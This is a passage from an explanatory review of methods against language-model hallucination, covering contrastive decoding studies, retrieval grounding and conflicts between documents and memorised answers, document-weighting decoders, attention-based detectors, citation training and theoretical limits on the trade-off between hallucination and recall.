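| TriviaQA, factual questions | 56.0% | 56.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| MMLU, broad knowledge | 42.7% | 41.2% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a scene continues | 75.6% | 73.8% |

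These results suggest little overall loss of recall, since the scores on factual questions rose slightly. They are much weaker evidence about fluency, because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure perplexity or repetition or ask anyone to judge the writing. The closest test of fluency was HellaSwag, where the most natural continuation is usually the right one, and its score dropped the most. In a long answer, a subtraction that favors "Sahara" could affect every sentence.

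### Objects that are not in the picture

Researchers have tested contrastive decoding most thoroughly on models that describe images. These models often mention objects that aren't in the image, an error called object hallucination, and especially objects that usually appear with the ones that are. For example, a model given a picture of a dining table may mention chairs that aren't there. Object hallucination is a convenient test of spurious associations because people have already listed what many of the images contain.

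Two common tests are CHAIR and POPE. CHAIR compares the objects in a model's description with a list of those in the image. The sentence-level score, CHAIR-S, is the share of descriptions with at least one invented object, and CHAIR-I is the share of object mentions that are invented. A model can lower both scores by mentioning fewer objects, so neither measures recall. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer to half of them is "yes". In its adversarial version, the absent objects are ones that often occur alongside those in the image.

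Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs the model once on the original image and once on a copy obscured by random noise. The noisy copy shows little, so the model should fall back on its associations and name chairs it can't see. Subtracting the scores for the noisy copy from the scores for the original should leave what the model learned from the image.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that the noisy image had a different effect. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open image model, did not start to see objects everywhere. It answered "no" more often, and its share of "yes" answers on one POPE set fell from 39.2% to 28.2%. Subtracting these scores therefore pushed the final answers towards "yes". This helped when the share of "yes" answers stayed below the correct 50%, and hurt when it ended up above 50%:

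| POPE set | Greedy: right | Greedy: "yes" | VCD: right | VCD: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO images, random absent objects | 87.1% | 39.2% | 88.6% | 46.4% |
| COCO images, adversarial | 83.6% | 42.6% | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| GQA images, adversarial | 80.9% | 54.0% | 78.0% | 63.3% |

VCD did worst on the adversarial questions, which are about objects that often appear together. Yin and colleagues then wrote a rule that changed the answer to "yes" whenever the model was nearly undecided. The rule got 89.6% of the first set right, more than VCD, although it did nothing to correct hallucinations.

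They also found that the cutoff could explain gains over ordinary sampling. In one example, when asked about a cell phone that wasn't in the image, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would give the wrong answer about one time in eleven. A cutoff of 0.1 removes any answer with less than a tenth of the top answer's probability, which here is 9.12%. That removes "yes", so the model always answers correctly. Greedy decoding would have had the same effect. On the adversarial GQA questions, sampling got 75.1% right, VCD 76.4%, and sampling with only the cutoff 76.3%.

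### Replacing the subtraction with noise

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, directly tested whether the subtraction responds to hallucinations in multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which handle images as well as text. They compared 257 false "yes" answers with 3,453 true ones, all given by LLaVA-1.5-7B on a set of 9,000 POPE questions. A useful correction should push the false answers away from "yes" more strongly than the true ones.

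VCD's push distinguished false answers from true ones with an AUROC of 0.523, where guessing gives 0.5. The subtraction moved 96.5% of the false answers further towards "yes". Bendre and colleagues found out why by training a probe to predict from the model's activations whether an object was present. The probe still worked fairly well when the model was given the noisy image, so both passes contained some of the same useful information, which the subtraction cancelled out.

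A negative result like this could mean the test wasn't sensitive enough. To check, Bendre and colleagues used the probe's predictions to build an artificial correction that did push false answers away from "yes". This correction scored 0.885 on their test, so the test should have detected a real effect of similar size.

They then replaced the subtraction with a constant that raised the score for "yes" by the same amount on every question. The best constant got 86.86% of the answers right, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.04% for VCD. This comparison favors the constant a little because they chose it using the same questions. But a constant equal to VCD's average shift, which needed no such tuning, still got 86.48% right.

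Yes-or-no questions might be a poor test of a method meant for writing, so Bendre and colleagues also had three models describe 500 images. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one object not in the image. Self-introspective decoding (SID) replaces the noisy image with the pieces of the original image that the model attends to least.

| Decoding method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
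|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with only the cutoff | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models and needs only one pass. Differences of two or three points could be chance with 500 images, but chance is a less likely explanation for the gap on LLaVA, where the hallucination rate was 57.2% with VCD and 50.0% with greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern when both methods used greedy search, with VCD raising the rate from 21.6% to 25.4%. Their rates are lower overall, possibly because their descriptions were shorter and left less room for mistakes.

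In another test, Bendre and colleagues kept the cutoff but replaced the subtraction with random noise that had the same average and spread. Invented objects appeared in 51.4% of descriptions with noise matched to VCD and 51.5% with noise matched to SID. The noise did better than VCD and about as well as SID.

Their evidence on single words is weaker. VCD had raised the scores of 66.5% of the invented objects that appeared in LLaVA's descriptions, but this figure would probably be high anyway, because raising a word's score makes it more likely to be chosen. Among the top ten candidates at each step, chosen or not, VCD raised the scores of about half of both the invented objects (49.7%) and the real ones (53.3%). On LLaVA, SID showed the intended pattern, raising the scores of 38.8% of the invented objects and 58.7% of the real ones. On the other two models, it raised the scores of most objects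 of both kinds.

### Some second passes work better than others

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, found that VCD's failure does not extend to every form of contrastive decoding. They showed models 2,000 images, each with a list of one object that was present and four that weren't. They chose some of the absent objects because they often appear with the objects in the image. They then measured whether the subtraction raised the real object's score relative to the others, before any cutoff. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with α at 1:

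| Second pass | Subtraction favored the real object | Right answers | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.1% | – | – |
| Noisy image (VCD) | 41.6% | 69.2% | 62 | 100 |
| Misleading instruction (ICD) | 93.6% | 77.5% | 135 | 8 |
| Least-attended pieces of the image (SID) | 74.7% | 81.5% | 288 | 81 |
| Most-attended pieces of the image (AvisC) | 98.3% | 83.1% | 255 | 15 |

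The last column shows the percentage of otherwise correct answers that each method made wrong. It was 7% for VCD, nearly 6% for SID and about 1% for AvisC. Stronger subtraction widened the differences between methods. With α at 3, accuracy rose to 87.2% for AvisC and 83.2% for ICD, but fell to 77.2% for SID and 63.3% for VCD. AvisC also improved the results of the three other models in the study, whereas ICD made two of them worse.

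These results are good evidence that the choice of second pass matters, but they don't fully answer the earlier criticism, because Chen and colleagues compared the methods using sampling instead of greedy decoding. If the second pass mostly gives flatter scores than the first, subtracting it widens every gap between the options, so the model samples the highest-scoring option more often. That option is usually right, so accuracy would rise even if the subtraction contained no information about hallucinations.

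AvisC nearly always favors the real object in a list, but its advantage also disappeared when LLaVA wrote full descriptions. On AMBER, another set of images, 46.4% of ordinary descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 48.0% with AvisC, 46.4% with VCD, 40.2% with ICD and 39.0% with SID.

AMBER also measures coverage, a form of recall: the share of the objects in an image that the description mentions. Coverage was 50.7% for ordinary descriptions and between 51.5% and 52.3% for the four contrastive methods, so there was no sign that these methods left out more real objects. On POPE, the share of present objects that the model correctly identified fell from 74.4% to 72.9% with ICD but rose with the other three methods. With VCD and SID, the rise was partly due to the model answering "yes" more often, whether or not the object was present.

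The effects on writing are less clear. Contrastive decoding acts on every token, so it also changes words that have nothing to do with the objects. Chen and colleagues tested five methods, and all of them made LLaVA use more adjectives, numbers and other descriptive words. To test whether this style could lead to errors, they had the model continue 120 descriptions after either a neutral passage or a more colorful one that mentioned no new objects. The model invented an object in 20.0% of continuations after the neutral passage and 31.7% after the colorful one. A more colorful style could therefore lead to more false statements later in the text.

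Yin and colleagues found slightly lower scores for VCD on two other tests of written answers. On NoCaps, a captioning test, the score fell from 83.8 to 81.2 under greedy search, and on LLaVA-Bench, a set of varied requests about images, it fell from 65.7 to 64.6. Neither test separates fluency from accuracy, so we can't tell from these scores how much worse the writing became, if at all.

### Does the criticism apply to CoDA?

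Zhang and colleagues compared CoDA with greedy decoding from the start, so its gains can't come from a cutoff that makes sampling behave like greedy decoding. If anything, the comparison put CoDA at a disadvantage, because its answers were sampled at a moderate setting. Its cutoff of 0.01 is also ten times looser than the 0.1 usually used in the image experiments. A shift towards "yes" can't explain better results on proverbs or names either.

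CoDA's second pass is also more precise than adding noise to an image, which degrades everything in the image but leaves some of the important information in place. Masking "African" removes only the condition that the model failed to use, so the difference between the passes should contain more of the information the model needs.

But a different crude shift could explain some of CoDA's gains: simply penalising the model's most probable answer. This would work well on the MemoTrap proverbs, where the familiar ending is always wrong, and on NQ-Swap, where the memorised answer is always wrong, without detecting any ignored word. It would do badly on ordinary proverbs, where the familiar ending is right. CoDA's results on the general tests make this explanation less likely, since always rejecting the most probable answer would have ruined the TriviaQA score, but they don't rule out a milder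 penalty.

To help settle this, researchers could compare CoDA with masking a randomly chosen word, adding random noise of the same size as CoDA's subtraction, and lowering the score of the most common answer by a fixed amount. Zhang and colleagues tried other ways of choosing which words to mask, using four programs that pick out names and similar terms, and accuracy stayed within about four points of the original method on every task. This shows that CoDA doesn't depend on one way of selecting words, but all four programs choose meaningful words, so they didn't test random ones.

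For now, the evidence for CoDA is better than for VCD, though it comes from two older models and short answers. None of the three main tests covers real but little-known facts, such as Elvis Crespo's birthplace. MemoTrap and NQ-Swap test whether a model follows its prompt, and Overshadowing uses invented facts. The 2.2-point gain on NaturalQuestions is probably a better estimate of CoDA's effect on everyday questions than the 27.9-point gain on random tokens.

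### The cost of extra passes

Most forms of contrastive decoding need no training, but every answer takes more computation. A full second pass for each new token roughly doubles the amount. CoDA also has to find the ignored word first, which can take one more pass for every token in the prompt. A computer can run these passes in parallel, which may shorten the delay. Contrastive decoding also needs the probabilities of many possible tokens, which companies that sell access to chatbots often don't provide.

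DoLa needs much less computation because both sets of scores come from the same pass. SID repeats only the later layers and uses a small part of the image, 100 of 576 pieces in Chen and colleagues' tests with LLaVA. Other methods need more computation. *CRoPS* (2026) subtracts several error-prone passes at once because a single one may not capture every source of hallucination. Three such passes would take about four times the computation of ordinary decoding, and according to the paper, passes that resemble each other may add delay without further benefit.

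*Thinking by Subtraction* saves computation by applying the contrast only where the model is uncertain about the next token. This suits reasoning errors, the paper's main concern, but would miss the confident errors that dominant associations cause.

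## Does retrieved text override a false association?

Contrastive decoding can only bring out an answer that the model has learned. If the model never learned where Elvis Crespo was born, someone has to supply the fact, usually by putting a document that states it into the prompt. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or retrieval grounding. It typically works like this:

1. A program splits a collection of documents into short passages.
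2. When a question arrives, a search program scores the passages against it. A keyword search looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight. An embedding search turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and compares the lists. Many systems combine the two.
3. The program puts the highest-scoring passages into the prompt along with the question.
4. The model writes its answer as it would for any other prompt.

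In the last step, the passages affect the answer through associations, like the rest of the prompt, so nothing forces the model to use them. In the earlier invented example, "Elton John" had a probability of 0.10 and "Elvis Crespo" 0.02. If a passage about Crespo's birth in New York makes his name ten times as likely, its probability rises to 0.20, above Elton John's. If the passage makes his name only four times as likely, its probability rises to 0.08, and "Elton John" is still the more likely answer. The search doesn't change the model's parameters, so the false association is as strong as before when someone asks the same question without the passage.

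### How much a search helps

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. The March 2025 version of the game's wiki contained the answers to 700 of the questions. The researchers ran some models both with and without thinking, which made 40 combinations. Average accuracy rose from 24.3% without a search to 68.5% when the prompt included five passages from the wiki.

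Part of that gain came from questions the models would otherwise have declined. Subtracting a model's accuracy from the share of questions it attempted shows roughly how much it lost to wrong answers, with partly right ones counting as half wrong:

| Model | Right, no search | Right, one search | Wrong, no search | Wrong, one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 76% | 44% | 19% |
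| GPT-5 mini | 38% | 74% | 38% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, no thinking | 22% | 77% | 75% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 68% | 68% | 29% |

The search removed more than half of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and over a third of GPT-5 mini's. These models are smaller or older than today's leading models, which can recall more facts without searching and so probably have less to gain. The wiki in the test also always contained the answer, which isn't guaranteed on the open web.

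### When the search misses the right document

The search in *DeclineCraft* returned five results, which included the passage with the answer for 91.0% of the answerable questions. The most accurate model got 77.2% right, so some of the errors must have occurred even though the search had found the right passage. Strict marking may explain part of the gap, because the three language models that graded the answers differed by up to 12 points in their average scores.

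*IRB* (2026), a method for generating factual tests automatically, attributes errors more to the search. All the models tested did well when the five retrieved documents included all the information needed to answer. When the search failed, the strongest models often declined to answer instead of inventing something.

The imbalance that causes overshadowing can also skew search results. A search for a successful singer whose name begins with "El" matches far more pages about Elton John than about Elvis Crespo, so it may return several passages that support the wrong answer. Thakur and colleagues built a milder version of this problem into their test by opening each question with a short scene from the game. In one, a player rides a horse towards a fence, then asks how much protection a certain kind of horse armor gives. For 71.3% of the 300 questions that the wiki could not answer, the search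 returned at least one of the passages on which the scene was based, none of which contained the missing fact. When the researchers removed the scenes, all ten models they retested became better at responding that they lacked the answer.

### When the model ignores the document

To test whether a model relies on a document or its memory, researchers give it text that contradicts what it has memorised. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts that made claims such as "the capital of Poland is London" and then asked about the same fact. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory across six kinds of fact. Some small models followed the prompt only because they had no memorised answer. For instance, the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author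 of any book in the test.

Whether a model answers from memory or from the document can easily change. Changing only the wording of the question, such as by opening with "Of course", changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points according to the paper's results, or 80 according to its abstract. Chat training made the Ministral models rely more on memory and the Qwen3 models less. A fluent passage elaborating on the false claim made every model more likely to accept it. Inserting an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the claim and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's acceptance from 29% to 93%, but lowered acceptance in many other models.

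Fouilhé and colleagues also converted the output of each layer into token probabilities. In every model family, the probabilities of the memorised answer and the prompt's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This fits the idea that the document competes with the stored association instead of erasing it, but the result shows only where in the network a preference becomes visible, not what produces it.

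Stronger models also fall back on memory, mostly when a document is hard to believe. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, instructed GPT-5.2 to answer using only a given passage. It scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted what it had learned in training than when the passage agreed with its training. One such claim was that a dance party had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. Rejecting that claim is sensible in most settings, but a model that rejects whatever is implausible given its training will also reject a document that corrects one of its false associations.

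### When the model believes a false document

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a single false sentence in front of each of 450 questions, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In a second test, the model first answered the question itself and then saw the sentence. In a third, with 100 questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model repeated the false answer:

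| Model | Sentence first | Own answer first | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Without the sentence, GPT-5.5 had answered only 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%, so some of these false answers replaced other false answers. But the sentence also overrode what the models knew. In a version of the test where the prompt included the models' earlier answers, GPT-5.5 abandoned 98.2% of its correct answers and Claude 93.2%.

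A plain statement in the prompt can therefore override almost any stored association in these models, true or false. A correct document would very probably change their answer from Elton John to Elvis Crespo, and an incorrect one could then change it to a wrong answer. Well-known facts were somewhat harder to override. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of the best-known. (The paper's discussion mistakenly gives the 94.6% figure for well-known facts.) This pattern is unhelpful for correcting overshadowing, because frequent exposure can strengthen a false association as well as a true one.

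The results also help explain why earlier experiments disagreed. As Jeripity Venkata recounts, Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their memorised answer about 47% of the time, whereas Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the document about 96% of the time. Longpre's group had swapped a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original answer. Xie's group had used fluent passages written to support the new answer. NQ-Swap, on which CoDA made one of its larger gains, contains passages with swapped names, so it may exaggerate how often models ignore a well-written document.

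Telling a model to trust its own knowledge is a less reliable defence than the last column of the table suggests. When Sun, Bai and Dredze told GPT-5.2 to answer only from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its memory, 71.8% with one that contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% with one that contradicted it plausibly. Their passages were longer and more realistic than a single sentence, and their questions had more than one defensible answer, which probably made the model more likely to follow the passage. They also found that restating the passage made models rely on it more, which helped when the answer was supposed to come from the passage but hurt otherwise. A developer therefore has to decide in advance whether the model's memory or the documents deserve more trust, or find a way to check the documents.

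### When the documents do not contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang et al., 2024) defines context as sufficient if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a program can apply it without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments of sufficiency matched human labels for 93% of 115 difficult examples.

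By this standard, the documents supplied with Musique, a set of questions that combine several facts, were insufficient 55.4% of the time. The leading models of 2024 answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the documents were insufficient. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, sometimes the documents supplied one missing step, and sometimes they guessed correctly. Declining to answer whenever the documents were insufficient would lose these correct answers. The models also gave some wrong answers when the documents were sufficient, so better retrieval alone would not have removed every error.

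Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models less willing to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents answered many of the questions. The unanswerable questions in *DeclineCraft*, about items that joined the game after the wiki's cutoff date, isolate the undesirable part. These are averages over the 40 combinations of model and setting:

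| | No search | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |
| Unanswerable: admitted not knowing | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied that the item exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: gave an answer | about 50% | about 30% | about 36% |

A single search made models more accurate and more honest about missing information. Further searches added less than one point of accuracy and undid a quarter of the improvement in honesty. For example, after one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly said that it had no information about a creature called a Sulfur Cube. After searching again, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and used that to answer. The extra passage introduced a spurious association that was not in the original prompt.

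Thakur and colleagues count it as an error when a model denies that an item exists, because the model can't know what developers added after its training data ends. When a player asked about copper horse armor, Qwen3 32B said that the item didn't exist and so would give no protection, but it gives 4 armor points. If such denials were treated as reasonable refusals to answer, some models would be judged less harshly, especially recent Qwen models.

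Neither size nor release date predicted how often a model declined to answer unanswerable questions. With one search, the rate was 71.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 13.0% for Qwen3-Next 80B. Training a model to decline raised the rate but greatly reduced recall. Trust-Align 3B declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its base model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *RefusalBench* (2025) therefore counts false refusals, where the documents contain the answer, separately from missed refusals, where they do not. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports both problems across 16 models. The smaller models tended to answer every question, and the larger ones trained to follow instructions declined too often.

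Joren and colleagues obtained a better balance by leaving the answering model unchanged and training a simple classifier to decide whether to show its answer. The classifier uses the model's stated confidence and a separate program's judgment of whether the documents are sufficient. Among the questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The sufficiency judgment could be particularly useful against dominant associations because it depends on the documents, not the model's confidence. For example, a model may be certain about Elton John even though no retrieved passage gives his birthplace.

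Retrieval also makes each answer slower and more expensive. The passages in *DeclineCraft* were about 1,500 characters long, so five of them add roughly 1,900 tokens to the prompt, at four characters per token. Repeated searching can triple that, and the user has to wait for each search and each decision about whether to search again.

### Giving the document more weight

If a model has the right document but gives it too little weight, a program can increase the document's influence as the model writes. It runs the model with and without the document and combines the scores:

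new logit = w × (logit with the document) + (1 − w) × (logit without it)

When w is 1, this is ordinary decoding. Context-aware decoding (CAD), a 2024 method, sets w above 1 to amplify the document's effect on the model's predictions. It uses the contrastive rule described earlier, but leaves the document out of the second pass.

If the document raises Crespo's probability from 0.02 to 0.08 and leaves Elton John's at 0.10, Elton John goes from 5 times as likely as Crespo to 1.25 times as likely. With w at 1.5, the ratio of Elton John's probability to Crespo's becomes 1.25^1.5 / 5^0.5, or 0.625, so Crespo is now 1.6 times as likely as Elton John. The same calculation would amplify the effect of a false document just as strongly.

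CAD also affects the writing, because it favors words that the document made more likely, including words that only repeat the document. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat in which someone asked whether the model knew any famous Madonna songs. With CAD, the model copied a line about her bestselling albums from the supplied text and never answered the question.

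### Mixing the two passes instead

Yang, Si and colleagues propose Collaborative Decoding (CoDe), which uses the same formula with w between 0 and 1. The pass with the document provides the facts, and the pass without it, which sees only the conversation, helps the answer sound natural. The method sets w anew for each token:

w = δ × C(with) / [C(without) + δ × C(with)]

C is the model's confidence in each pass, calculated as the square root of the highest token probability divided by the entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread. δ grows as the two passes disagree, so that the document counts for more when it conflicts with the model's memory:

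δ = γ × exp(divergence between the two passes)

The divergence is zero when the passes give identical probabilities and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms or 1 with base-2 logarithms. If γ is 1 and the model is equally confident in both passes, w ranges from 0.5 when the passes agree to at most 0.73 when they disagree completely.

Mixing alone would therefore make overshadowing worse. In the Crespo example, a w of 0.5 would make Elton John 2.5 times as likely as Crespo, up from 1.25 times with the document alone. A dominant association also makes the model more confident in the pass without the document, which lowers w when the document is most needed.

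CoDe compensates with a second step that reranks the most probable tokens:

score = (1 − β) × mixed probability + (β/2) × (similarity to the document + attention to the document)

Similarity is the closest match between the model's internal representation of the candidate token and those of the document's tokens. Attention is the largest attention weight between the candidate and any part of the document. The program then picks the token with the highest score. In one example, the model's memory favored 14 as the number of seasons Michael Jordan had played for two teams, and the reranking changed this to the document's 15.

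Yang, Si and colleagues compared CoDe with ten other decoding methods. These are some of the results for Llama-2-7B on FaithDial, a set of conversations with supporting text:

| Method | Judged faithful | Similarity to the document | Variety of wording | Fit with the conversation | Use without copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 86.9 | 60.9 | 31.4 | 57.3 | 30.0 |
| Top-k sampling | 75.3 | 56.8 | 36.2 | 57.2 | 34.5 |
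| CAD | 90.4 | 67.0 | 29.2 | 52.8 | 21.7 |
| CoDe | 90.8 | 67.0 | 35.6 | 57.6 | 29.9 |

CoDe was as faithful as CAD, and its wording was nearly as varied as with sampling. It copied less than CAD and about as much as greedy decoding. Five people compared answers to 200 test prompts. They preferred CoDe's answers 1.5 times as often as greedy decoding's for naturalness and 1.25 times as often for creativity. For creativity, they preferred CoDe's answers 5.5 times as often as CAD's. They rated CoDe significantly more faithful than each of the four other methods.

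Without the reranking, the share of answers judged faithful fell to 85.5%, slightly below greedy decoding. So the improvement in faithfulness seems to depend on the reranking, while the mixing seems mainly to help the style. The similarity measure is a weak test of this because the reranking itself rewards tokens that resemble the document.

CoDe helped larger models less. Compared with greedy decoding, it raised the share of responses judged faithful by 2.4 points for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, 1.6 points with 7 billion and 0.7 points with 14 billion. On NQ-Swap, Llama-2-7B got 26.3% right with greedy decoding, 31.6% with CoDe and 31.9% with CAD. These results are therefore stronger evidence that grounded answers can sound natural than that mixing can override a strong false association. Like CAD, CoDe needs no training but runs the model twice for each token.

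### Detecting whether the model looks at its source

A program can also check how much attention the model pays to the document. Chuang (2026), in *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, describes a detector called Lookback Lens. For each attention head and each new token, it calculates

lookback ratio = attention to the source / (attention to the source + attention to the new text)

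Both quantities are averages per token, so a long document doesn't automatically get a high ratio. If a head gives source tokens an average weight of 0.003 and newly written tokens an average of 0.001, the ratio is 0.75. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, and a simple classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of their ratios accompany false statements. For some heads, a lower ratio goes with true statements, perhaps because these heads keep the answer consistent with what the model has already written.

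The classifier can guide the writing as well. The model proposes eight continuations of eight tokens each, the classifier picks the one least likely to be a hallucination, and the process repeats. Chuang trained the classifier on about 1,000 news summaries, then tested it on summaries from another collection and on questions with supporting documents:

| Llama-2-7B with | Correct summaries | Correct answers |
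|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| Lookback Lens | 58.6% | 74.2% |
| A classifier using other internal signals | 47.5–48.9% | 73.0–73.9% |
| A model trained on 731,000 examples to check support | 59.0% | 74.2% |

The other classifiers also chose among eight continuations, so having more candidates does not alone explain the improvement in summaries. General writing quality, as scored by GPT-4, stayed the same. The method is much less reliable as a detector. Its AUROC was only 0.66 when it was transferred between summaries and questions, in either direction, and scored fixed windows of eight tokens. It also doesn't measure whether the source is true, and a model may attend closely to a misleading document.

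### Training a model to cite its sources

SelfCite, another method in Chuang's thesis, trains a model to cite the sentences that support each statement. It tests a citation by removing text from the prompt and measuring how the probability of the statement changes:

reward = log P(statement given only the cited sentences) − log P(statement given everything except them)

In one example, a model writes that cacti have spines for defence and to save water. This statement has a probability of 0.98 given only the cited sentence and 0.01 given the document without that sentence, so the reward is ln(0.98/0.01), or 4.6. A citation scores well if the cited sentence is both sufficient and necessary for the statement.

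This reward could also help expose dominant associations. If "Elton John" has a probability of 0.9 whichever passages are in the prompt, no citation can earn a reward much above zero, which suggests that the answer came from memory. However, SelfCite uses the reward only to change citations and keeps the model's statements as they are, so it makes errors easier to find but does not correct them.

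Chuang applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained to cite. For each statement, the model proposed ten citations, and the one with the highest reward became the preferred example in further preference training. The citation F1 score, which combines how fully the cited sentences support the statements with how many of those sentences are relevant, rose from 73.8 to 77.9. Also choosing the best of ten citations when answering raised the score to 79.1 but required more computation. Anthropic's commercial citation feature scored 81.3.

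Requiring citations can make answers less correct. Llama-3.1-8B, which was not specifically trained to cite, scored 68.9 for correctness without citations and 63.3 when it had to include them. The model trained to cite scored 69.6 with citations before SelfCite and 69.8 afterwards.

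## Must fewer hallucinations cost recall?

Most methods for reducing hallucinations also lose some correct answers. This loss may be a flaw in the methods, or it may be unavoidable. Theorists have found several settings in which it is unavoidable, but each depends on assumptions that real language models only partly meet.

### Facts with no pattern

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study facts that a model can only memorise, such as phone numbers. They imagine a huge collection of plausible claims, of which a random few are true and the rest count as false. The training data includes every true claim and contains no errors. The model gives each claim a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be true. A model with enough memory would make no mistakes, so any errors come from limited memory.

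Memory here means the information the model holds about which claims are true. When true claims are a tiny share of the total, the minimum is

bits per fact = average over true claims of log₂ [P(score given a true claim) / P(score given a false claim)]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the scores of true claims differ from those of false ones. Guo and Li prove that to reach a given error rate, a model needs at least as much memory as the smallest divergence compatible with that rate, and that some system can come arbitrarily close to this minimum. Such results are called rate-distortion theorems because they relate the amount of storage (the rate) to the amount of error (the distortion).

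A simple storage scheme shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a model must accept all n true claims but may also accept a fraction q of the false ones. It could use a long, fixed list of random sets, each containing a fraction q of all claims. A set contains any one true claim with probability q, and all n of them with probability qⁿ. The model would have to search about 1/qⁿ sets to find one that contains them all, and storing that set's position in the list takes n × log₂(1/q) bits. With 5 bits per fact, q is 1/32, and with 10 bits it is 1/1,024. Each extra bit per fact halves the share of false claims the model accepts.

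A model could also save memory by forgetting some facts, but Guo and Li prove that the only optimal solution under the standard logarithmic loss gives every true claim the same high score. It gives most false claims a score of zero and the rest the same score as the true ones. These hallucinations do not come from spurious associations, since the claims have no pattern, so weakening associations would not remove them.

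Guo and Li tested this by training small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Storing the list exactly would take about 58 bits per string. The models held roughly 2 bits per parameter, so the middle-sized one, which had one parameter per string, held roughly 2 bits per string. For 2 bits per string, the formula gives a q of 1/4. As predicted, some false strings scored as high as true ones, and the information in the scores was only about 12% above the minimum for the models' error rates. Giving true strings more weight in training made the models recall more of them but also accept many more false ones.

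They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, on 10,000 numbers, either random or taken from real books' ISBNs. The results were 14–22% above the theoretical minimum. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, which stored at most about 0.27 bits each, so a model's usable memory for facts can be much smaller than its size suggests. In all these tests the models judged claims instead of writing answers, so the tests support the memory argument but do not show how often a chatbot hallucinates for this reason.

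### How much recall a lower error rate costs

Xu and colleagues derive a numerical limit for a model that accepts every claim with a score above some threshold. Suppose the scores contain at most R nats of information per fact, where a nat is 1.44 bits, and the model accepts a share a of the true claims. The share of false claims it accepts is then at least

exp(−(R + h(a)) / a)

where h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a). This is the binary entropy, which is 0 when a is 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when a is 0.5. The limit again assumes that true claims are a vanishingly small share of the total. With R at 5, it gives these values:

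| Recall | Minimum share of false claims accepted | Per million false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0067 | about 6,700 |
| 90% | 0.0027 | about 2,700 |
| 50% | 0.00001 | about 11 |

A small loss of recall can therefore prevent many errors. Giving up a tenth of the true claims lowers the minimum by 60%. Giving up half of them frees enough memory to use 10 nats for each of the rest, which alone would lower the minimum to 0.000045. The entropy term lowers it to a quarter of that, because the forgotten facts aren't fixed in advance and the model can drop the ones that are hardest to fit.

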